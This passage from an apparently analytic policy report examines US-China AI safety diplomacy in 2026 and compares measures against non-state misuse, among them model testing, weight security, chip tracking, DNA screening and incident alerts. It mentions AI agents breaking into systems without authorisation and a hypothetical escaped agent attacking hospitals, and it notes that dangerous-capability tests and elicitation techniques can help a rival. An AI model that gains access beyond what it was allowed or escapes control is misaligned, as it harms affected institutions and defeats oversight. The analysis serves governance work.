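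Xi met Trump in Washington on 24 September. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting. According to the ministry, Xi proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and said that AI must stay under human control. "Misuse and abuse" could include terrorism, but also a government's cyberattacks or a company's deepfakes, and it is unclear from the account whose misuse Xi meant.

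A few hours before the meeting, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it ...". But according to the Chinese government's account, he told Xi that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

The two governments then announced the same agreement in almost the same words. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council called it an AI dialogue, though the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Both governments promised a "next exchange" in or by November,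 which suggests they counted talks around the visit as the first.

Neither passage mentions non-state actors or gives an example of an incident. Bessent still listed non-state actors as a possible topic that month, so the United States hadn't dropped the subject. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That work concerns the risk of war between states.

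China's delegation had treated runaway AI as a theoretical problem in Geneva, but now its president was insisting on human control. The summer's break-ins may have persuaded Beijing that the danger was real. Beijing may also find it convenient to stress a danger that has so far come mostly from American companies. Both explanations could be true, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

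### What Shenzhen added

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave a longer list of purposes for the dialogue. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, though VOA noted that he didn't say whether this channel was working yet.

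Better testing could still help against criminals, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability before release can add safeguards or hold the model back. But the testing could just as well be meant to prevent accidents, and the reported parts of the speech don't connect it with non-state actors.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. He also praised the two countries' cooperation against illegal drugs and online fraud, which are largely the work of non-state actors. Beijing is evidently willing to help Washington fight some criminals, but it didn't describe the AI talks as part of that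 effort.

The next day Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". The Chinese account had not mentioned this. Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

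The two versions differ a great deal. Suppose a general approves an operation and a group of drones then chooses its own targets. This would satisfy Bessent's second version, because a human approved the operation, but it could break the first, because the drones decide whom to attack. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, similarly asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike, and adds that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account contains no specific limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that the understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks, so for now it depends on Bessent's description.

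If Bessent's description is accurate, the talks have produced an understanding about the governments' own armed forces, the subject that a focus on terrorists was supposed to avoid. It doesn't restrict what either government may give a proxy.

The table compares the accounts since May 2026.

| Date | American account | Chinese account | Mention of non-state actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Bessent describes a protocol; the fact sheet contains nothing on AI | The two governments will hold a dialogue | Bessent only |
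| September, Washington | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and an incident channel | The same, and Xi adds "misuse and abuse" and human control | Bessent only, as a possible topic |
| 10 November, New York | Testing, human judgement and incident alerts | None | None reported |
| 19–20 November, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Safety risks and human control | None reported |

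The presidents' meeting may have been the November exchange that both governments had promised, or officials may have held one separately. NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) notes that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Neither government appears to have announced anything further on AI between the Shenzhen meeting and early December.

### Does the American lead make talks possible?

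Bessent told CNBC in May that he didn't think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He thought Beijing was interested in talks because the United States led, and American practices and values would therefore set the standard for the world.

Bessent's view has some logic, because a country that is behind has more to gain from learning how the leader tests its models, and the leader can share that knowledge without giving up its advantage. Chinese companies' alarm over Mythos also fits his view. But the United States was ahead during the Geneva talks too, and they made no progress. Rivals don't generally need one side to be ahead in order to talk, either. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in numbers.

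Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. A country that expects to catch up in two years has little reason to accept the leader's rules now. The Los Angeles Times adds that China could emphasise its weakness to win concessions. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization, an agreement that Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage.

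McGuire still thinks the dialogue is worthwhile, because it could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. He has also argued for keeping tight controls on chip exports to China. These positions are consistent as long as the United States doesn't offer more chips in return for talks, and the administration has roughly followed this approach. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump and discussed AI safety with him.

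This is better than what happened in Geneva, where chips dominated the talks. But it isn't a very demanding test, because the presidents apparently agreed on little that would require either country to give anything up. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* suggests that Xi was friendly partly to prevent further chip controls. The controls may therefore give Beijing a reason to keep talking, as long as it thinks talking might soften them.

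McGuire said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. If he is right, talks would succeed if they produced a working incident channel and some shared testing methods, and a joint system for keeping models from criminals would be too much to expect.

Senator Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that even talking to China was wise. He told Semafor after the Beijing summit that he worried about the theft of intellectual property and that China might not be a "trustworthy partner". Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to a dialogue but wanted details. James Lankford, a Republican, supported a dialogue because he wanted some international agreement on limits.

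Blumenthal's worry applies more to some measures than to others. Engineers who explain in detail how they test a model for dangerous abilities may reveal how to produce those abilities. An alert that an AI agent has escaped and is attacking hospitals reveals much less. Distrust still limits the value of such an alert, because the other government may suspect that it is a cover story for a deliberate attack.

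In May Bessent treated the danger of misuse as a reason to cooperate with China. He now also uses it as an argument for competition. On 20 November he said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. He didn't say who the attackers were, but criminals have used such models, usually through ARTEX. A technological lead may help American companies find and fix flaws first, but it can't stop people from using an open-weight Chinese model they have already downloaded.

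### How Chinese scholars see the talks

Chinese scholars have written more about non-state actors than their government's announcements might suggest. Their opinions aren't official policy, but they help shape the debate in China. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises what several of them published around the May summit.

Xiao Qian considers cross-border risks the most pressing, and her examples include non-state actors gaining the ability to carry out cyber and biological attacks. She calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and would start with narrow subjects where the two countries' interests overlap. A text from CISS, where she is deputy director, warns that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and that neither country would benefit. Bessent made a similar argument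 in May.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao gives more weight to the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. He wants to extend it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and to add more detailed rules about how armed forces may use AI. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so governments would have to agree on which uses to rule out. He also lists terrorist misuse, but only as one of several civilian problems, along with deepfakes and AI's effects on employment.

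Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai is the most specific about what China would refuse. She accepts cooperation on serious risks such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud and loss of control, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States alone. Bessent said on the same day that the administration would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". These positions are hard to reconcile, even though both speakers support talks.

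Cai also warns that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian technology as a security matter. She says governments should not restrict things such as open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange and the movement of skilled workers on such broad grounds. Six months later the United States restricted the renting of chips in data centres, which is a cloud service. Washington had strategic reasons for the rule that have little to do with terrorists, but many Chinese readers will probably see it as an example of what she feared, especially since Bessent talked about dangerous Chinese models and chip restrictions in the same interview.

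She objects to security as an "all-purpose" justification but accepts it for specific high risks. Some exception is needed, because nearly every dangerous use of AI begins with a civilian model, and a rule that civilian AI must never be treated as a security matter would rule out most measures against terrorists. But her exception is hard to apply because Washington and Beijing disagree about which civilian technologies are that risky, most clearly in the case of open-weight models.

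Cai and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large think tank in Beijing, also disagree about who should take part. CICIR argues that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead the world towards effective governance. Cai says governance cannot become a closed club and must include developing countries. The agreed dialogue involves two governments, so for now it is closer to CICIR's view.

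### What the incident channel still lacks

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. The experts VOA interviewed after the September summit suggested different ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Chan expected the governments to focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

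Suppose, as an invented example, that agents from the two countries get into outside systems without permission 500 times a year, and that five of those cases do serious harm. If every unauthorised entry triggers an alert, officials receive about ten alerts a week and may stop reading them carefully, because 99 out of 100 are minor. If only serious harm triggers an alert, they receive five a year, but each arrives after the damage has begun. A threshold based on what an agent could do next might work better, but officials would have to judge that within hours and with little information.

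Of the summer's two break-ins, the attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold, because agents got into an American system, but it might not meet Chan's. The break-in at the Australian portal would not meet Triolo's, because the portal was in neither the United States nor China. Australia would have to learn about such an incident some other way.

Governments also can't report incidents they haven't heard about. Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then need technical staff to run the channel, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. An ordinary diplomat might not know whether a report of "unauthorised tool use" describes a small error or the start of an attack. Neither government has announced who the technical staff would be. The staff would also need a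 way to reach their leaders quickly, and Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks they should do so whenever an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

Whether the channel lasts may depend on who staffs it. The Americans who led the Geneva talks held posts that a new president could reorganise or leave empty, and that channel ended soon after Biden left office. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. If the government tells Beijing about a company's failure, the company will want to know exactly what the message contained.

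For the argument about non-state actors, the most important open question is whether an "incident" includes a deliberate attack. Sisson describes two kinds of possible incident: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. If the governments include both, they could use the channel to warn each other that a gang has stolen a model or that a terrorist group is using one. If they include only the first kind, American officials who learned that criminals were using AI to attack Chinese banks would have no duty to warn China through the channel.

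## What can governments do together, and what would it cost them?

The United States and China have agreed to set up an incident channel. Researchers and officials have proposed other measures that could help against non-state actors. Governments could share methods for testing models, exchange information about malicious users, agree on standards for protecting model weights, check who rents large amounts of computing power, track AI chips, and require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

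Governments can compare these measures by asking which route to harm each one closes, whether it requires the rival's help, what the rival could learn from it, and whether anyone can check that the rival is doing its part.

### Three kinds of security

Hendrycks and colleagues group most measures against terrorists and other rogue actors into three kinds. Compute security means knowing where high-end AI chips are and keeping them from those actors. Information security protects model weights and the research ideas behind them. AI security makes models harder for users to misuse, through refusal training, filters, identity checks on customers and government tests of the safeguards.

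They expect every defence to have holes, so they recommend using many at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three kinds of security independently stops 80% of the attackers who encounter it. An attacker who must get past all three would succeed 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But an attacker who downloads an open-weight model avoids information security and most of AI security, and needs only enough chips to run the model, so the chance of success is 20%.

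Partly for this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist. They intend these controls to give governments time to make infrastructure more resilient and stockpile protective equipment, and don't think any of the controls will work forever.

### What cooperation could give away

Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in working with a rival. Joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It could expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid that researchers study to model attacks on it. It could also let the rival do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

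They rate four areas of technical work against these dangers. Verification means checking claims about a model or data centre, such as how much computing power a company used. Protocols are written standards and procedures. Infrastructure is shared software and computers for safety research, and evaluations are tests of what models can do.

| Area | Makes AI more capable | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do damage |
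|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols and verification are the safest areas for cooperation, because a protocol mostly records what both sides already know, and the two sides can agree in advance on what verification will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries could photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

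The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they cover the risks of cooperating but not the benefits. Protocols may be safe partly because they require little of the parties. Verification can also reveal more than the parties intend. For example, an inspector counting the chips in a data centre may see how the owner protects the site.

Many supporters of US-China talks would start with evaluations, which are riskier than protocols by these ratings. The Carnegie Endowment recommended this in May 2026 because neither country had an AI equivalent of the car crash test. Existing tests were immature and mostly unstandardised, and a model can change after release when its developer updates it or users discover new abilities.

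### How a biological test could help a rival

Suppose American scientists offer China a test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The test consists of questions, correct answers, instructions for getting the best performance out of a model, and a pass mark.

The test questions show what American weapons experts worry about, and the answers may contain the knowledge that the test is meant to keep from terrorists. The instructions for questioning the model are sensitive too. Testers need them because a model that looks harmless when a beginner questions it may do much better with an expert, but anyone who wants a more capable model can use the same techniques. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers now build this technique into their products.

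Even the scores from a test for a dangerous ability are useful to someone who wants that ability. Suppose a laboratory has 20 versions of a model whose scores average 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of the 20 will score about 49% on average and the worst about 31%. A safety team would need the test to find the lowest-scoring version and release it, and a weapons programme would need the same test to find the highest-scoring version and keep it.

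The Americans could reduce this risk by keeping the questions secret and running the test themselves on a Chinese model. China would then have to trust a test it couldn't see and give a rival access to its model. Early trials suggest that a secure computing environment can keep the test data private, which would solve part of the problem. Alternatively, the scientists could discuss only how to design a good test. Much of that is already public, since Hong and colleagues published the design of their laboratory trial, which used harmless tasks as stand-ins for building a virus.

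*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) suggests that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. This is sensible if the main fear is a terrorist using a Chinese chatbot, but less convincing if it is the Chinese army, which may gain the extra 2% and not need the safeguards. The rule would also be hard to apply, because nobody can reliably measure either percentage before sharing the technique.

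### Testing that already takes place

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together government testing bodies, began work in November 2024. Its members included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In its first joint exercise, members tested one of Meta's open models using software from the British and Singaporean institutes. They tested fairly harmless abilities, such as academic knowledge and performance in different languages. By mid-2025 members were also testing whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or helped with cyberattacks. The exercises help members compare results, but give them no power to delay a model's release.

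China could join such exercises without seeing any classified tests. A bigger obstacle may be that it is unclear who would represent each country. According to the Asia Society, Beijing has no body with clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models, and several ministries and agencies have a stake. The American process is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies are competing to lead it.

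The United States needs China's help to get a dangerous Chinese model tested before release, when the developer can still hold it back. Once a Chinese company has published a model, the United States can test it without that help, as CAISI has done with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

### Malicious users

Chan wants the two governments to share what people tried to do with a model, examples of their prompts, their patterns of behaviour and perhaps their identities. This could reveal an attacker who asks an American model for one part of a plan and a Chinese model for another, even if neither company saw anything alarming on its own.

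American companies already do some of this among themselves. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund Hong and colleagues' trial, agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses in safeguards. The forum has no Chinese members, and no company can report what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

The United States and China also set a modest precedent in 2024, when they agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But sharing a prompt that gets a model to write malicious code is riskier than sharing a report of money laundering, because the prompt shows the other government how to do it, and a spy agency could use it on any model with the same weakness. Companies could fix the weakness before telling Beijing, but Chinese developers would then get the warning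 late.

Compliance is almost impossible to check. If China reported no cases for a year, the United States couldn't tell whether none had occurred, Chinese companies had missed some, or Beijing had kept some secret.

### Guarding the weights

American and Chinese companies can each protect their model weights without the other country's agreement. But each country has an interest in the other's security, because a leak from either could harm both. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could agree on general standards, such as how special hardware should protect the keys to a model, while each company kept its own arrangements secret. Independent inspectors could then confirm, without holding the weights, that a company met the standard.

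Sharing security methods is difficult because each government's spies are among the thieves the other's companies fear most. An American expert who explained how a laboratory stops intruders would also be telling Chinese intelligence what it had to get past. Standards designed to stop gangs and disgruntled employees, roughly RAND's SL3, are safer to share than those designed to stop states.

Some strategists don't want security that would keep states out. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that deterrence by sabotage depends on imperfect security. It has to stop non-state actors but still let rival governments see and disrupt one another's projects. It is hard to imagine a company designing security to that specification, especially as AI agents make gangs more capable.

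For now, a joint standard would also protect little in China, because almost all the leading Chinese models are open. It would be much more useful if Beijing began to keep the most dangerous Chinese models inside the country.

### Chips and the people who rent them

Hendrycks and colleagues propose requiring sellers of high-end AI chips to get a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and to report any resale. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there. The chips could also report their location.

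Location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a known landmark. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If an authentic answer arrives within 2 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 400 kilometres, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the landmark. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner. Several landmarks can therefore confirm which country a chip is in, though not which building.

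Chip tracking is more useful against a group that wants to train a large model than against one that wants to run an existing model made by someone else. About 20 chips are enough to run Kimi K3, and a customer can rent them by the hour without moving them. Only the company renting them out can then identify the customer. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs by them, but it left office without finishing the rule.

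The threshold for such checks is difficult to set. If they apply only to customers who rent 1,000 chips or more, a gang running Kimi K3 won't be checked. A threshold of 20 chips will also cover thousands of start-ups and university groups, and the gang may still avoid detection by renting through a front company. Attackers can also use a cloud company abroad, so here too the country with the laxest rules matters most.

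Americans design most of the world's leading AI chips, so the United States could add tracking to them without China's agreement. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects China to produce only about 2% of the AI computing power of American firms in 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if Washington treats chips like uranium, Beijing will too. But tracking is a poor subject for cooperation with China as long as it helps to enforce an embargo against the country. Hendrycks and colleagues' own example of smuggling is a company in Singapore that secretly sends chips to China. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed mandatory location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors.

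### DNA orders

Screening orders for synthetic DNA closes part of the route to a biological weapon, whichever AI model the attacker uses, if any. Suppliers check who the customer is and compare the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. Screening might also discourage people from trying, since fear of being traced apparently kept Aum Shinrikyo from ordering microbes.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of suppliers that screen voluntarily, says its members have about 80% of the world's capacity. The remaining 20% is a serious gap because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Some laboratories can also make DNA on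 their own machines, so no supplier sees what they make.

AI is making screening harder. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of the redesigned versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

Governments have been slow to make rules, and the rules are incomplete. In 2024 the United States decided that federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that screen, but this policy did not cover private customers. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, but officials missed his 90-day deadline. Britain's guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

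Screening would still be one of the best subjects for US-China cooperation. It doesn't affect who leads in AI, and each side would learn little about the other except which sequences it considers dangerous. If both governments agreed, each could also check the other's suppliers by placing test orders, as the Massachusetts researchers did, which would cost less than verifying most other proposals.

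### Alerts

An alert helps only after something has gone wrong, mainly by making the victim less likely to blame and attack the wrong country.

A crisis phone line helps only if the other side answers. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings to build habits of contact before a crisis. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think such talks can last if they are regular and narrow in scope, and if both sides see some practical value in them.

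Governments could also agree on what an alert must contain and what the receiver should do with it. In November 2026, public statements still didn't cover what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues include common incident definitions under protocols, the safest of their four areas.

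### The measures compared

| Measure | Route it closes | Needs the rival? | What the rival could learn | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing methods | Release of a model whose dangers the developer missed | Yes, before a Chinese release | How to find and improve dangerous abilities | Partly, by testing released models |
| Information on malicious users | Misuse through monitored accounts | Yes | Monitoring methods and ways past safeguards | Hardly |
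| Standards for guarding weights | Theft and leaks | Only for weights the rival holds | Little from general standards, much from detailed ones | Partly, with independent inspectors |
| Identity checks on computing power | Training or running models on rented chips | Yes, because customers can go abroad | Little, unless governments share customer lists | Partly, through test purchases |
| Chip tracking | Large private training projects | Not much yet | Where data centres are and how large | Fairly well for new chips |
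| DNA screening | Building a pathogen from ordered DNA | Yes | Which sequences cause concern | Well, through test orders |
| Incident alerts | None, but they reduce mistaken retaliation | Yes | Companies' failures and victims' weaknesses | Only afterwards |

DNA screening does best on these tests. Sharing information about malicious users, which sounds most like ordinary police work, does worst. It could reveal a lot, and neither government could tell whether its rival was withholding information.

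### Exchange, red lines or mutual limits?

People who favour US-China talks disagree about what the talks should achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and describe how they test models and reduce risks. They rule out bargaining, so neither side would adopt a precaution only because the other did. They also want to keep chip controls off the agenda.

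Sheehan calls this approach "AI safety in parallel", and it doesn't require trust. Americans shouldn't simply believe a Chinese official who says his government takes a risk seriously, but a long technical conversation will often show whether his side has worked on it. Sheehan thinks the United States could also learn from China, which has four years' experience of making companies register and test their models. He would end the talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade cooperation on safety for chips.

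Parallel exchange should work for precautions that are light enough for each country to want anyway. In the earlier example about leaks, neither state would act first, and parallel exchange could give them the reassurance they needed. It couldn't make them adopt controls so burdensome that each would rather leave them to the other. Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough.

Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, is more ambitious. He proposes a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments would define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft, and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote the proposal, think it is too much for the next phase of talks.

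The red line on non-state actors would probably be the easiest to agree on, but for biological weapons it would largely repeat Resolution 1540. The other red lines would limit what the governments do themselves. The closest precedent is a 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, which ChinaTalk describes as short-lived and unenforceable. A red line against stealing models would also be unenforceable unless the victim could prove who did it.

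McGuire wants mutual constraints eventually, but thinks an effective agreement is out of reach for now. He accepts that a biological attack by a non-state actor could be catastrophic for both the United States and China, but he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind and would break any agreement that stopped it from catching up. He would therefore first close the loopholes in chip controls, which he says could widen the American lead from 8 months to between 18 and 24 months. He thinks China might then accept limits on itself in return for modest limits on American AI.

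R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* gives a reason to doubt that such limits would work even then. Countries could check compliance with naval treaties by counting tonnage, but AI has no equivalent measure, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. A country that complies is therefore held back while one that cheats gains.

McGuire says that nobody could verify an agreement today. He expects China to comply after the gap has widened because it would fear detection by superior American models. This assumes that better AI will solve the verification problem, which is possible but unproven. His main historical example doesn't quite fit his policy either. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis and signed their first agreements nine months after it. They were responding to a shared fright,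 and McGuire thinks it would be irresponsible to wait for another one.

Pressure could also make the non-state problem worse. Cheung and Wang think Beijing promotes open models partly to make up for its shortage of computing power, so tighter chip controls may give it another reason to keep publishing weights that criminals can download. Triolo doubts that deeper safety talks could survive the diplomatic effects of tighter controls, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened its rules, which is some evidence against his view, but the meeting produced little.

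These designs are partly compatible. Governments could begin with an exchange about testing and DNA screening, and add red lines if the exchange went well. McGuire also supports a dialogue limited to safety. The main disagreement is about whether China will give up anything that matters to it. Governments could find out through technical meetings, which require fairly little of them.

### Acting alone

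In June 2026 the United States took a much blunter approach with the licensing order that led Anthropic to switch off its Mythos and Fable models worldwide. The order came three days after the company released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Export controls normally cover goods and technical information, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls extending them to AI models and access to those models unprecedented. The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

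Anthropic complied with the US order within about a day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government had not published the order, so outside lawyers had to rely on Anthropic's account of it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

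The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June after reviewing what it called "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as covering both models. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote two weeks later that the government was still limiting Mythos 5 to approved American users. If they are right, that limit must have had some basis other than the withdrawn controls.

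The episode shows how quickly one government can act. No treaty could have stopped access to a dangerous model within a day. Washington didn't have to negotiate, reveal a test or trust anybody, and it could easily check compliance because the models ran on one American company's machines.

But nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Taken literally, the order would have barred a Canadian hospital's security team from using the models but allowed an American extremist to use them. It kept the models from American criminals only because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were American and shut everyone out. That also took the models away from American companies that might have used them to repair their software.

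The order also had no effect on anyone else's models. In the same month, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which, in CAISI's tests, did nothing to stop users from building exploits. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, even a perfect American restriction would delay attackers by only about that long, unless the open models learn their skills from the American ones.

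A government acting alone has options at home besides shutting models off. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* suggests that the United States could require companies that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and cloud providers, to host only foreign open models that have passed American safety tests. This wouldn't stop a determined gang, which could download the same weights from a Chinese site. But it could give Chinese developers who want American customers a commercial reason to improve their safeguards, even without an agreement with Beijing.
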